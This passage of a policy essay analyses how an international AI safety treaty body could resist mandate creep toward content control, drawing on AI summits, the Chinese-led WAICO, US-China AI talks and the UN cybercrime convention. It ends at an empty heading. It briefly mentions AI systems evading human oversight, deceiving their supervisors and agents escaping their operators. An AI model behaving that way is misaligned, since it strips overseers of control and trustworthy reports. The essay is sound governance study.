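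The second weak point is the protocol, a supplementary treaty that can add offences. Once 60 states have joined the convention, their conference can adopt a protocol by consensus or, if efforts to reach consensus fail, by two-thirds of those voting. The General Assembly also told the negotiating committee to meet again about two years after the convention's adoption to work on a draft protocol covering, among other things, "additional criminal offences". Governments that lost the argument over extremism and false information can raise those subjects again in that committee.

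A protocol would bind only the countries that chose to join it, and the Budapest Convention shows that this can protect a country that objects. Its negotiators could not agree on provisions about racist material because of American free speech law, so in 2003 they put them in a separate protocol. The United States joined the main convention but not the protocol, and both remain in force.

### Why the second text passed

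The voting rules explain at most part of the difference. A simple majority could change the telecommunications regulations, whereas the cybercrime committee needed two-thirds if consensus failed, a rule the General Assembly adopted in 2021 on Brazil's proposal. But the sentence that split the Dubai conference won 70 per cent of the votes for and against, so it would have passed under a two-thirds rule too. The two-thirds rule did give Western governments a better chance of blocking speech offences, and everyone could negotiate with that in mind.

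What each side stood to gain probably mattered more. The United States and Europe had little use for new telecommunications regulations because their operators relied on commercial contracts, so they lost almost nothing by walking out. A cybercrime treaty had more to offer, since American and European police wanted evidence from countries outside the Budapest Convention and poorer countries wanted help against online fraud. If Western governments had left, Russia and its partners might have written the treaty without them. Many developing countries that had backed ITU in 2012 also did not support Iran's attempt to delete a human rights clause.

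Listing specific offences also helped the cybercrime negotiators. In Dubai, delegates excluded "content-related aspects" in one general sentence, then adopted an article on spam that half of them thought was about content. The cybercrime negotiators argued over each offence by name, so a government could check the final list and see that extremism was missing, without relying on anyone's interpretation of a general phrase. They also had two and a half years of sessions, compared with two weeks in Dubai, so a late proposal was less likely to catch governments unprepared.

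The second treaty passed without a vote, but it received fewer signatures when it opened in Hanoi in October 2025 than the first had received in Dubai. It drew 72, including those of Britain, the EU, China and Russia. The United States did not sign, saying it was still reviewing the text. The convention takes effect only after 40 ratifications.

Governments also reached agreement partly by postponing the hardest question. A government that wanted speech offences could accept the short list and hope that a later protocol would add them. The founders of an AI body could make the same bargain over disinformation. The United States would not have to join a disinformation protocol, but the same secretariat would probably serve both agreements, so American dues might help pay staff who judge what chatbots say about politics.

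## What pressure to expand would an AI body face?

Since 2023 governments have discussed AI at a series of summits, in a network of testing institutes, in a new organisation in Shanghai and in talks between the United States and China. None of these forums has a mandate limited to catastrophic risks, but their records give some idea of what members would ask of a body with one. So far governments have asked for development help much more often than for content control.

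### Four summits, four agendas

Britain called the first AI summit, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, to discuss the dangers of the most advanced models. The 28 countries that signed the Bletchley Declaration, including the United States and China, warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and were particularly concerned about cybersecurity and biotechnology. They mentioned disinformation in the same sentence, and bias, privacy and help for developing countries elsewhere, so even the narrowest of the summits touched on most of the subjects that crowded later agendas.

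South Korea, which hosted the next summit with Britain in May 2024, added innovation and inclusion as themes equal to safety. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also signed a statement there that gave the series' most precise account of the two dangers on the short list. It described models that could help non-state actors make chemical or biological weapons, and systems that could evade human oversight. The ministers planned to develop thresholds for such severe risks before the next summit. China took part in the meeting but did not sign the statement.

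The thresholds are missing from the statement issued in Paris in February 2025. France, with India as co-chair, had renamed the event the AI Action Summit and shifted its focus to jobs, energy use, market concentration and access for poorer countries. About sixty countries signed, including China, but the United States and Britain refused. Vice-President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and he attacked heavy regulation and authoritarian censorship. The British government complained that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal properly with national security. The wider agenda therefore led Britain, which had founded the summit series, not to sign.

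India's AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, went further in the same direction. Its organisers chose "people, planet and progress" as their motto and set up seven working groups, only one of them on safe and trusted AI. The others covered topics such as skills, science and access to computing power. Nearly ninety countries and international organisations endorsed the declaration, this time including the United States, Britain and China, probably in part because it was voluntary and required little of them.

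| Summit | Subjects added or given more weight | Subjects dropped or reduced | Main sponsor of the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Dangers of the most advanced models | None, as the first summit | Britain |
| Seoul, 2024 | Innovation, inclusion, thresholds for severe risk | Safety as the sole theme | South Korea |
| Paris, 2025 | Jobs, energy, market concentration, public-interest AI | Thresholds for severe risk | France, with India |
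| New Delhi, 2026 | Skills, shared resources, economic development | Severe risk as a leading subject | India |

These changes required no amendments, because the series has no founding treaty and each host picks the themes. A treaty body would have a standing programme and a budget, which should slow such changes. But if its chair rotated and could set the agenda, a member with other priorities would eventually hold the post. The New Delhi result suggests that many governments would welcome a shift towards development.

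The summits dealt less with content, and democracies were as responsible as other countries for including it. Britain ran the Bletchley meeting that produced the disinformation clause. In Paris, the signatories promised to keep addressing AI's risks to "information integrity", a phrase vague enough for both France and China to accept.

### The testing institutes drop "safety"

The Seoul summit also led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. It had ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the EU, but not China. Its programme was broader than its mostly technical staff might suggest. One of its first three lines of work was synthetic content (images, sound and text made by AI), and governments and foundations pledged more than $11 million for research on it. This was work on content, although the main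 interest was in labelling and detecting fakes, which is far from policing political opinion.

The members then changed their institutes' names and duties. In February 2025 Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, a national version of an exclusion clause. But in the same announcement the government gave the institute a criminal misuse team, whose subjects included fraud and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. The United States dropped "safety" from its institute's name that June. In December 2025 the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

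The new name probably made it easier for the United States to stay. But it describes a function and not a subject, since a measurement scientist can test a model for knowledge of pathogens, political bias or skill at accounting. A neutral title might help a catastrophic-risk body attract members, but the treaty alone would then have to define what the staff should measure.

### A development organisation in Shanghai

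The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has the breadth that supporters of a narrow mandate want to avoid. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Laos and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026, according to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that WAICO had 38 founding members by November and that China was the first to approve the agreement. The standing committee of China's legislature approved it on 6 November (Beijing Daily, 2026). The agreement takes effect after three ratifications, so it then needed two more.

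Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has summarised the agreement. Article 2 gives WAICO four purposes:

- to develop and apply AI that centres on people and is available to all;
- to expand cooperation and build an "open, fair, just and non-discriminatory environment" for AI's development;
- to narrow the gap between countries in access to AI;
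- to address AI's "risks, challenges and impacts" together, while promoting AI that is safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy.

Article 3 limits WAICO to civilian AI and lists its functions. The organisation is to match members that need AI services with members that can supply them, help countries build skills, and support joint research and open-source software. It is also to align members' development strategies, governance rules and technical standards, and to promote convergence with UN work on AI.

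Safety therefore appears in one of the four purposes, with no list of dangers. "Risks, challenges and impacts" could cover pathogens, unemployment or a forged video of a president. The functions are milder than the purposes, since none of the functions Magliveras lists would let staff inspect a laboratory or test a model without its owner's consent. The breadth may matter little while WAICO runs training courses, but it would matter more if members relied on the power to align governance rules and wrote a common standard for what chatbots may say.

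Most of the rest of the text is about development. Members could also cite its promise of a "non-discriminatory environment" to complain about American limits on chip exports. Sovereignty, though not one of the four purposes, is prominent in the Global AI Governance Initiative that Xi proposed in October 2023. Under that initiative, suppliers of AI should respect other countries' sovereignty and obey their laws. António Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of the initiative, according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026).

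WAICO's supporters stress representation. Xi presented it as China's answer to the call of the Global South, and Guterres told the same conference that AI "cannot be governed by a handful of countries or a handful of companies". Kazakhstan's president, Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, thinks it could become a leading institution in the field. The supporters' strongest argument is about access, because many members have few advanced chips and no large model of their own, and no Western-led forum has offered them a permanent seat and a secretariat.

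Magliveras is more doubtful, calling WAICO a project that one state has devised and so far carried out. He thinks its future will be uncertain if few other states ratify the agreement. He also cites a suggestion from the Carnegie Endowment that China will use WAICO's work to influence discussions at the UN. That seems plausible, because the agreement makes convergence with the UN process one of WAICO's functions. If WAICO did write binding rules, Magliveras argues, the UN could hardly leave them out of its own debates.

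The voting and funding rules would make it easy for WAICO to expand. Its council decides by consensus if it can and otherwise by two-thirds of the members present and voting, with a quorum of two-thirds. If all 38 founding members joined, 26 would make a quorum, and if only those 26 voted, 18 votes would carry a decision. The council may also accept money from companies, individuals and outside governments, provided the money does not distort the organisation's purposes, which are so broad that this condition would rule out few donations.

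WAICO could partly help the founders of a catastrophic-risk body, who could refer governments to it for training or equipment, much as they could refer them to the International Telecommunication Union for technical standards. But governments that belonged to both WAICO and the new body could agree on a common programme beforehand, and might ask the new body to adopt WAICO's definitions of risk to avoid conflict between the two.

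### Washington and Beijing start to talk

The US and China held their first dialogue on AI during the eighth round of their economic and trade consultations, according to China's commerce ministry, as reported in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). After those talks with Vice-Premier He Lifeng in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he wanted protocols on the main risks, and he named out-of-control agents and non-state actors, including those in cyberspace, according to 信報財經新聞's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* (roughly, "Bessent says China and the US will hold AI safety talks again in Shenzhen in two months"). These risks were close to the short list, with hacking added.

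When Trump and Xi approved the plan later that month, the wording became much looser. Their governments would "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open a channel for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which differ on the forum's name. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term, but the Chinese text still called it the "AI Dialogue".

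"Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI, so today the two titles mean the same thing. But many researchers use the word for systems far more capable than any human. An American official who later wanted to exclude a subject could use that narrower meaning, while a Chinese official could cite "AI" to include chatbots, face recognition or chips. If a treaty's two language versions differed in this way, its mandate would be in dispute from the start.

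The meaning of "incident" is even less certain. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the American fact sheet does not define the term. Before the summit, US officials had proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security, but under Chinese law some political content counts as such a threat. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) adds that it was unclear what notice each side would give the other.

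Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, tried to set an outer limit, writing that the United States favoured diplomacy on the subject but that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". He also rejected any "globalist scheme of control". According to Stan, the United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI. Kratsios's warning concerns functional scope, since under it the two governments could discuss almost any subject as long as nobody acquired authority over American companies.

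Chinese officials want the talks to contribute to global AI governance. Asked whether the dialogue would be a sufficient framework for that, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the UN should remain the main channel, with the American talks alongside it, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). In October the foreign minister, Wang Yi, called on the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", as Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026) reported. Wang's proposal is close to the drift Kratsios had warned against a month earlier.

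### Did the November round take place?

The two governments had promised another exchange in November. On the 10th, Bessent told an audience in New York that he expected officials to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A week later, the exchange still had no separate date. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that China's public summary of the September agreement listed neither topic, and that nobody had said who would staff the incident channel.

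Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) observed that the Chinese foreign ministry's account describes no specific safety mechanism. The most concrete result was the understanding on human involvement in military decisions, which Bessent described the next day.

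It is unclear whether officials also held the promised round. On 24 November, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (roughly, "What should the US-China AI dialogue discuss next?") that it was still scheduled for that month, and neither government seems to have announced a separate session. If the two governments counted the leaders' meeting as that round, it covered human control and military decisions, with no public agreement on what counts as an incident.

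Even so, the agenda had grown quickly. In May Bessent had talked about keeping advanced models away from terrorists. By September he had added runaway agents and hackers, and by November testing models before release and the conduct of military operations. These topics all involve serious dangers, so the growth may be welcome. Adding them was easy because neither government had accepted any duty. Members of a body with inspectors would examine each addition more closely.

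Some of the pressure comes from people who want the channel to work. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that without shared criteria for alerts, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) urged the two governments to get into the habit of talking before they need to. Abiri reasoned that an alert is useful only after something has gone wrong, so the next topic should be what developers must do before they release a powerful system.

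Each proposal is sensible, and each leads to the next. To send alerts, the body has to define an incident. That definition requires agreed tests, and once there are tests, someone has to decide what should happen to a model that fails. A body founded to pass on warnings could therefore become a regulator of model releases while still dealing only with loss of control. Kratsios would presumably object to that last step, and might object earlier.

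### How content control could enter

A government that wanted content control could more easily argue that the content was a form of a danger the body already covered than ask for content control openly. Several governments have made the necessary arguments in official texts.

Manipulation is the simplest case. China's 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative opposes using AI for "manipulating public opinion", spreading disinformation, or intervening in other countries' "social systems and social order". The references to social systems and social order describe stability goals, which protect a ruling party. At Seoul, ministers also mentioned manipulation, but they were describing how an AI system might deceive the people who supervise it. A delegate could quote both texts as evidence that governments agree manipulation is dangerous, even though the texts address different dangers.

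European governments would find it awkward to resist adding manipulation to the mandate, because their own code of practice for advanced models treats harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. Once it was added, staff would need a way to distinguish manipulation from persuasion. They might look for false accounts or hidden sponsorship, which are matters of fact. But members could press them to judge the message too, and to call a campaign manipulative because its claims contradicted the official view.

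A mandate that covers cybersecurity could also expand into controlling information, which some states treat as a security threat. In 2009, China, Russia and four Central Asian states signed an agreement on "international information security" through the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation. The threats it lists include information harmful to other states' social and political systems and to their "spiritual, moral and cultural environment". Two years later, China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan sent the UN a draft code of conduct under which states would curb information that undermines other countries' political, economic and social stability. A 2015 version, also sponsored by Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan, softened this but still asked states to curb information that incites separatism or extremism.

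These texts are older than modern chatbots, and the UN never adopted the code. They remain relevant because most lists of catastrophic AI risks include cyberattack. Suppose a treaty covered "threats to cybersecurity from non-state actors", which is roughly what Bessent asked for in September. China's Cybersecurity Law covers hacking but also forbids using networks to incite subversion or disturb social order. A Chinese official could in good faith regard an exile group in Prague whose chatbot answers questions about Tibet as a non-state actor that threatens cybersecurity. A treaty that instead covered unauthorised access to computers, or damage to them, would leave much less room for this reading.

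Unrest could enter an AI body's mandate as a type of incident. China's 2007 national guide to classifying information security incidents, GB/Z 20986, included a category for content alongside computer viruses. The category covered online discussion that grows into a sensitive public controversy, and messages that organise or incite assemblies and marches. Another standard replaced the guide in 2023.

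If protests broke out in a Chinese city after an AI agent abroad had posted thousands of messages about a factory accident, Beijing could use the incident channel to report an out-of-control agent and ask Washington to stop it. The request would be proper if the agent had escaped its operators, whatever it had posted, but it would be censorship if a person was directing the agent. American officials would have to find out whether anyone was directing it, and an international body would have the harder task of doing so for every member that sent such a report.

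This pressure may be moderate. China can already block foreign chatbots at home without an international body's help, and it might not want foreign staff to examine what happened in one of its cities. WAICO's four purposes contain no explicit content rule, even though China led the drafting and no Western government signed. Smaller governments may push more persistently. Jordan and Egypt asked for speech offences in the cybercrime treaty, and they have less power than China to make a foreign company remove content.

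### What Washington might add

American officials would make their own demands, and one already concerns the human role in military decisions. Bessent presented this issue as separate from the contest over AI. But outsiders could check a promise about it only if they knew how each army gives its orders, which the two governments would be very unlikely to allow. The promise may last longer as a bilateral understanding than if an international secretariat had to check it. WAICO's founders avoided the problem by excluding military AI altogether.

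A second demand concerns weapons in general. If the body took on Trump's plan to verify the biological weapons ban with AI, it would go from studying whether a model helps someone make a pathogen to watching laboratories for signs that a government was making one. The step would look natural because both tasks need some of the same biologists, but the body would then have to deal with states' own weapons programmes and decades of argument about how to inspect them.

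Export controls on chips would be another source of pressure. A few days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese customers rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. An international body that counted chips to detect dangerous training runs would hold records that American export officials want. China would probably ask the body to find that export controls make AI less safe. Bessent and He handle both trade and AI, so their officials could easily exchange a concession on one for a concession on the other.

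The United States might also want the body to assign blame, at least when others are at fault. Bessent holds OpenAI's managers responsible for the intrusion into Hugging Face and says that laboratories must answer for what their agents do. He has also called Chinese models "dangerous" and said that attackers are using them. If the United States asked an international body to investigate those attacks, it would invite the staff to judge disputes between governments over hacking, and China could ask them to investigate American laboratories in the same way.

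The most awkward American demand concerns political content, which the United States usually wants kept out of the mandate. When Vance complained in Paris about authoritarian censorship, he was in effect complaining about what Chinese models refuse to say, and American evaluators have already tested DeepSeek's models for political output. US officials could describe such tests as a defence of free speech and ask the body to run them on every model. The staff would then need agreed criteria for an unbiased answer about Taiwan, and China would insist on helping to write them.

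## Which drafting devices could hold the limit?

Requests for content rules or for the power to assign blame could reach an AI body as amendments, budget lines, donors' offers or staff papers, so no single clause would stop them all. Drafters can choose among about ten devices, each of which makes some of these routes harder. Most already appear in at least one treaty.

### The list, the exclusion and the limit on powers

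A closed list limits the body to the dangers its treaty names. Staff cannot add a subject by arguing that it resembles one on the list. But members can still vote to lengthen the list, and they can give the body new powers over subjects already on it.

The most recent test is the UN cybercrime convention, whose list of crimes is much shorter than Russia wanted. In a statement to the negotiators, the Russian Federation (2024) complained that the draft omitted its articles on terrorist and extremist crimes, and argued for an additional protocol. According to Just Security, the outcome was largely due to a coalition of democratic countries, so the list may have stayed short mainly because enough governments defended it.

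Before the UN Cybercrime Convention took effect, China and Russia revived demands that had been defeated in its negotiation. China, which had failed to get false information into the convention, has proposed an offence of intentionally spreading it with AI, according to Anjum and Abdalla (2026), in *What Will a Supplementary Protocol to the UN Cybercrime Convention Achieve?* Russia's new draft covers public disorder and material about history, along with any other intentional unlawful act that is committed with information technology and causes substantial harm. If enough states joined a protocol with that catch-all, the closed list would do little to limit the offences covered among them.

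Under the text of the UN Cybercrime Convention published by the Council of the EU, nobody may propose an amendment until five years after the convention takes effect. The convention can also be expanded through protocols, which have no such waiting period, although the conference needs 60 parties before it can consider adopting one. Governments have therefore begun to discuss new offences even though only three of the necessary 40 countries have ratified the convention (Propp 2026, *The Much-Criticized UN Cybercrime Convention Could Get Worse*). The United States calls the talks premature (Digital Watch, *UN Cybercrime Convention Protocol talks reveal competing visions*). If an AI treaty has a waiting period, it should cover both amendments and protocols.

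An exclusion clause names a subject that the body must leave alone. It helps counter the argument that work on a forbidden subject is only a means to a permitted end, though the World Bank and Interpol both narrowed their bans by reinterpreting them. The Council of Europe promotes human rights and democracy, and its 1949 statute excludes national defence from its scope. In August 1950 its assembly nevertheless debated the subject and voted 89 to 5 to call for a European army. The Council never acquired a military role, but NATO already existed and governments had little need to give the Council one, so it is hard to say how much the clause contributed.

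A complete ban on dealing with content would stop an AI body from doing its main job. Testers measure weapons uplift from what a model tells people, and the usual remedy is to make the model refuse. They also need to study messages in which a model deceives the people who supervise it. The exclusion therefore needs exceptions, which drafters should keep narrow. Three more paragraphs, which no government has proposed, could follow the two in the illustrative scope clause.

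> 3. The Organisation shall not assess or seek to limit what people or AI systems say, except for:
>
> (a) technical information that gives the help described in paragraph 1(a); and
>
> (b) an AI system's deception of its own operators.
>
> 4. The Organisation has only the powers stated in this treaty and any further powers without which it could not exercise them.
>
> 5. A decision that would add a subject or a power is an amendment, whatever its form.

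Under paragraph 3, staff could test whether a chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen, but not whether it praises people who would use one. A government might still call a militant group's manifesto "technical information", but that claim would be weak unless the manifesto contained instructions.

Paragraph 4 is a rule against implied powers. It resembles Article 157 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty that created the International Seabed Authority to regulate mining on the ocean floor beyond national jurisdiction. Article 157 gives the Authority the powers "expressly conferred upon it" and the incidental ones it needs to use them. This is close to Judge Hackworth's minority view in the 1949 case on the UN's implied powers. The Authority has kept to the seabed and its minerals, but few governments have had much reason to expand its role, so its record is only weak evidence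 that the rule works. The rule also doesn't stop members from reading a stated power broadly.

The cybercrime convention applies a similar rule to a single article. CADE's *UN approves its first comprehensive convention on cybercrime* describes how negotiators settled on an article about offences in other UN treaties instead of adding the extra offences Russia wanted. States must make those offences apply when people commit them through computers. The article's second paragraph rules out interpreting it as creating new offences under the cybercrime convention. An AI treaty could use the same technique wherever it refers to another agreement.

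### Fast updates for numbers

Paragraph 5 would be unworkable if every change to a test or threshold counted as an amendment. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that phases out gases that damage the ozone layer, solves this problem with two procedures for making changes.

The faster procedure, called adjustment, lets parties revise the figure for how much damage a listed gas does, or cut its production and consumption further. The secretariat must send out proposals at least six months before the meeting, according to the treaty text from METI, Japan's economy ministry. Parties must try for consensus, but if they fail, two-thirds of those voting can decide. The result binds every party, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after official notice, under the rule quoted in the University of Oregon's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

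Adding a new gas to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Parties sometimes adjust and amend the protocol at the same meeting, as they did in Montreal in 1997, according to a United Nations notice. They have made adjustments often, and UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists changes from the second meeting of the parties onwards, including rounds in 1992, 1995 and 1997.

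The voting rule also protects parties in the minority. At first, the two-thirds had to include parties responsible for at least half of total consumption of the gases. An amendment published by UNEP replaced this with separate majorities of the developing countries that have special terms under the protocol and of the other parties. An AI treaty could require separate majorities of the countries where companies train the most advanced models and of the other parties, so that neither group could set the thresholds alone.

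For AI, the adjustable part would be an annex listing test methods, the computing power above which inspectors examine a model, and the incidents that companies must report. The two dangers in paragraph 1 and the death threshold in paragraph 2 would stay outside the annex. Otherwise, a two-thirds majority could change the body's purpose by amending the annex.

Even this procedure may be too slow for AI. Parties adopted one set of adjustments on 7 December 1995, and it took effect on 5 August 1996, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996). Counting the six months' advance notice, at least fourteen months passed between proposal and effect. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, it would fall about eightfold in that time. A limit that was right when proposed would be far too high when it took effect.

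The emergency changes in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would be faster, but they last only thirty days unless a council approves a longer period. The council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can refuse. An AI treaty could combine this emergency power with the slower adjustment, so that a temporary limit stays in force while members consider a permanent one. The drafters would have to prevent the head of the body from repeatedly renewing a temporary limit.

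Binding countries that voted no also raises domestic legal problems. In 2006 a federal appeals court in Washington held that some later decisions by the protocol's parties, on exemptions for a pesticide, were not law that American courts could enforce. Congress might have to authorise updates to an AI treaty in advance or pass each one separately.

The Montreal Protocol did eventually take on a new subject, through the slower process of amendment. Manufacturers had replaced many of the banned gases with hydrofluorocarbons, which do almost no harm to the ozone layer but warm the climate. In October 2016 the parties agreed in Kigali to phase these down. The amendment took effect in January 2019, and the United States joined in 2022. The parties had an obvious reason to act, because their treaty had encouraged the use of the new gases. Still, a treaty about ozone now regulates substances to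 protect the climate, and every country bound by the amendment chose to accept it.

### Recounting the 2018 vote

The voting rule affects every other device, because members who can easily change the list or the exclusion clause don't need to evade them. In the OPCW's vote on naming those responsible for chemical attacks, 82 of 193 members voted for the British draft, 24 voted against and 26 abstained. The table applies different voting rules to those votes to show how much the rule matters.

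| Rule | Votes needed | Result with 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds of votes for and against (the actual rule) | 71 | Passes |
| Three-quarters of votes for and against | 80 | Passes |
| Four-fifths of votes for and against | 85 | Fails |
| Two-thirds, counting abstentions | 88 | Fails |
| Majority of all members | 97 | Fails |
| Two-thirds of all members | 129 | Fails |

The draft won 77 per cent of the votes for and against, so it would have passed under a three-quarters rule with two votes to spare but missed four-fifths by three votes. Its supporters might have reached four-fifths by persuading three opponents to change sides, or fourteen of the countries that abstained to vote in favour.

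Counting all members makes a bigger difference, since only 42 per cent of them voted for the draft. Forty-one members did not attend, and another 20 attended but did not vote. Under a rule that counts all members, each of these has the same effect as a vote against. According to the OPCW, the meeting's agenda passed by 98 to 9, which would have been a majority of all members with one vote to spare. Such a rule makes it hard for a determined group to widen a mandate, but it also means that governments can help block a proposal simply because they have too few diplomats to take part. Opponents could defeat a proposal by persuading small countries not to attend.

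Consensus would have let any one of the 24 opponents block the British draft, and it would have stopped the other side's text too. Russia and China had submitted their own draft, then withdrawn it in favour of one from Burundi, which Burundi withdrew after the British text passed. With both sides able to block, members would probably have adopted nothing, or a vague promise to strengthen the organisation, leaving the OPCW without a team to name the attackers in Syria.

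The Wassenaar Arrangement, in which about forty countries coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, works by consensus. Wasil and colleagues report accusations that Russia alone has used this rule to block updates to the control lists. If an international AI body required consensus for technical changes as well as for new subjects, a single member could block those changes in the same way.

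A founder veto lets a few named states block proposals. If the OPCW had given the United States and China a veto, the 2018 draft would still have failed, because China opposed it. But Burundi and Nicaragua could not have stopped it by themselves, so a founder veto blocks fewer proposals than consensus does.

The veto lets the founders block changes they oppose, but it doesn't stop them from agreeing to expand the mandate. In Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, amendments take effect as soon as the council agrees. Other parties may recommend changes but have no vote. Washington and Beijing could therefore add export controls, or a ban on some kind of content they both disliked, and everyone else would have to accept it or leave. To guard against this, the treaty should require any amendment to have both the founders' consent and the support of a large majority of the other members.

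### Money and lawyers

Donors can fund a programme that members would not have voted for, so voting rules must also cover donations if they are to limit the body's work. Scher and colleagues propose funding their body's regular budget through compulsory contributions from council members. The cybercrime convention encourages voluntary payments into a special UN account, but only to help developing countries carry out the convention. This ties the money to the treaty's purpose, but a similar rule would limit an AI body only if its purpose were narrower than WAICO's.

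An AI treaty could be stricter and let donors add money only to tasks that members have already approved in the regular programme. It could also limit donors' share of any programme's funding. Both rules should count lent staff and free computing time as money, since a company that sends ten engineers may influence the work more than one that sends a cheque. Limiting donors' share would greatly reduce what poorer bodies could do. At the IAEA, where donors must supply 85 per cent of the planned money for security work, a limit of one-half would leave most of that work undone unless members paid higher dues.

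The OPCW has a milder safeguard. Before the 2018 vote, its director-general circulated a note on what each of the three rival drafts would cost. Such a note cannot stop a proposal, but it makes it harder for members to approve one that looks cheap because a donor will pay for the first two years.

A legal panel could rule on whether a proposal falls within the mandate before members debate it. This can work, as it has in the European Union, whose court can examine a planned international agreement before the EU concludes it. In 1996 the court advised that the European Community had no power to join the European Convention on Human Rights, so supporters had to obtain that power by changing the treaties, a change that took effect in 2009. A scope ruling should likewise make supporters use the proper procedure, without deciding whether their idea is good.

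The Law of the Sea convention has an even closer model. If a quarter of the Seabed Authority's members ask whether a proposal fits the convention, the assembly must postpone its vote until a special chamber of judges gives an opinion. The chamber's advisory role is almost untested. In the Authority's first thirty years the chamber gave one advisory opinion, in 2011, which the Authority's smaller council requested under another article.

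Early review matters because ordinary dispute clauses take effect too late. Under the cybercrime convention, one state can take another to arbitration and then to the International Court of Justice, but only once a dispute exists, and any state can opt out of this procedure when it joins. By the time such a case ended, the disputed programme might have an office, a budget and several years of reports.

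The choice of judges is the weak point. If the assembly elects them by the same majority that wants to widen the mandate, they may reflect its views. A panel of two judges, one appointed by each founder, may never decide anything if both must agree. A reasonable arrangement might be five judges. Each founder would choose one, and those two would choose the other three from a list that members approved before any dispute arose. The panel would also need a deadline, perhaps sixty days, and a rule for what happens if it misses the deadline. Even a good panel would not always keep the mandate narrow, and in 2018 it might well have ruled for Britain.

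### Expiry, exit and another forum

A treaty can set an end date for the body's mandate, so that members have to renew it. The review of every programme at renewal is meant to catch gradual growth that nobody voted on. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty had an initial term of 25 years from 1970. In 1995 its members extended it indefinitely, and as part of the bargain Arab states obtained a resolution on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. A renewal meant to limit a mandate can also give members a chance to add new demands.

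A fixed term can also end a useful agreement or body. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, allowed only one extension, of five years. Russia stopped inspections in 2022 and suspended its participation in 2023, as Wasil and colleagues recount, and the treaty expired in February 2026 with no replacement in force. The joint investigation into chemical attacks in Syria ended in 2017 because Russia vetoed its renewal. A government that could not get content into an AI treaty might refuse to renew the whole body until other governments gave way.

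Scher and colleagues avoid this danger by giving their treaty unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years. Drafters who want some of the benefit of expiry could apply it only to additions. A programme outside the original work plan would end after three years unless members approved it again by the majority required for an addition. The original mandate would continue regardless of that vote.

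A right to leave gives members some influence over changes they dislike. The IAEA Statute lets a member withdraw after an amendment it opposes, but most of the agency's growth came through decisions and donor funding, which do not trigger that right. A better clause would also let a member withdraw when the legal panel found that a programme had gone beyond the mandate and members continued it anyway.

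How easy it should be to leave is a harder question. A party can leave the cybercrime convention with a year's notice and no stated reason. Scher and colleagues also require a year's notice, but a departing country must claim that extraordinary events have put its supreme interests at risk, and must then hand over or disable its large clusters of AI chips. This is reasonable, because a government might leave in order to build the system the treaty prohibits. But if a country must give up most of its AI industry to leave, its threat to leave will not restrain those who want to widen the mandate. Drafters could offer easier terms to a country that leaves over scope, provided the panel agrees that the scope has changed. Otherwise, a country could falsely claim a change in scope to get the easier terms.

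The force of a threat to leave also depends on which country makes it. If the United States left, the body would lose access to many of the companies it was meant to watch, while Uruguay's departure would hardly affect its work.

The last device is to send an excluded subject to another forum, where its supporters can pursue it and governments that object can stay away. Scher and colleagues point out that states have never formally amended the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, because they negotiated new treaties when new problems arose. One of these, the Moon Agreement of 1979, was meant to set up shared control of lunar resources. The United States, Russia and China never joined it but remain in the original treaty.

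A separate forum for an excluded subject needs its own staff and budget, or governments may end up paying for work they rejected. Governments can also bring the subject back by asking the two bodies to "coordinate". The founders of an AI body would not have to create a forum for every excluded subject, because existing ones include WAICO for development and the cybercrime convention for crimes.

### Three attempts to get past them

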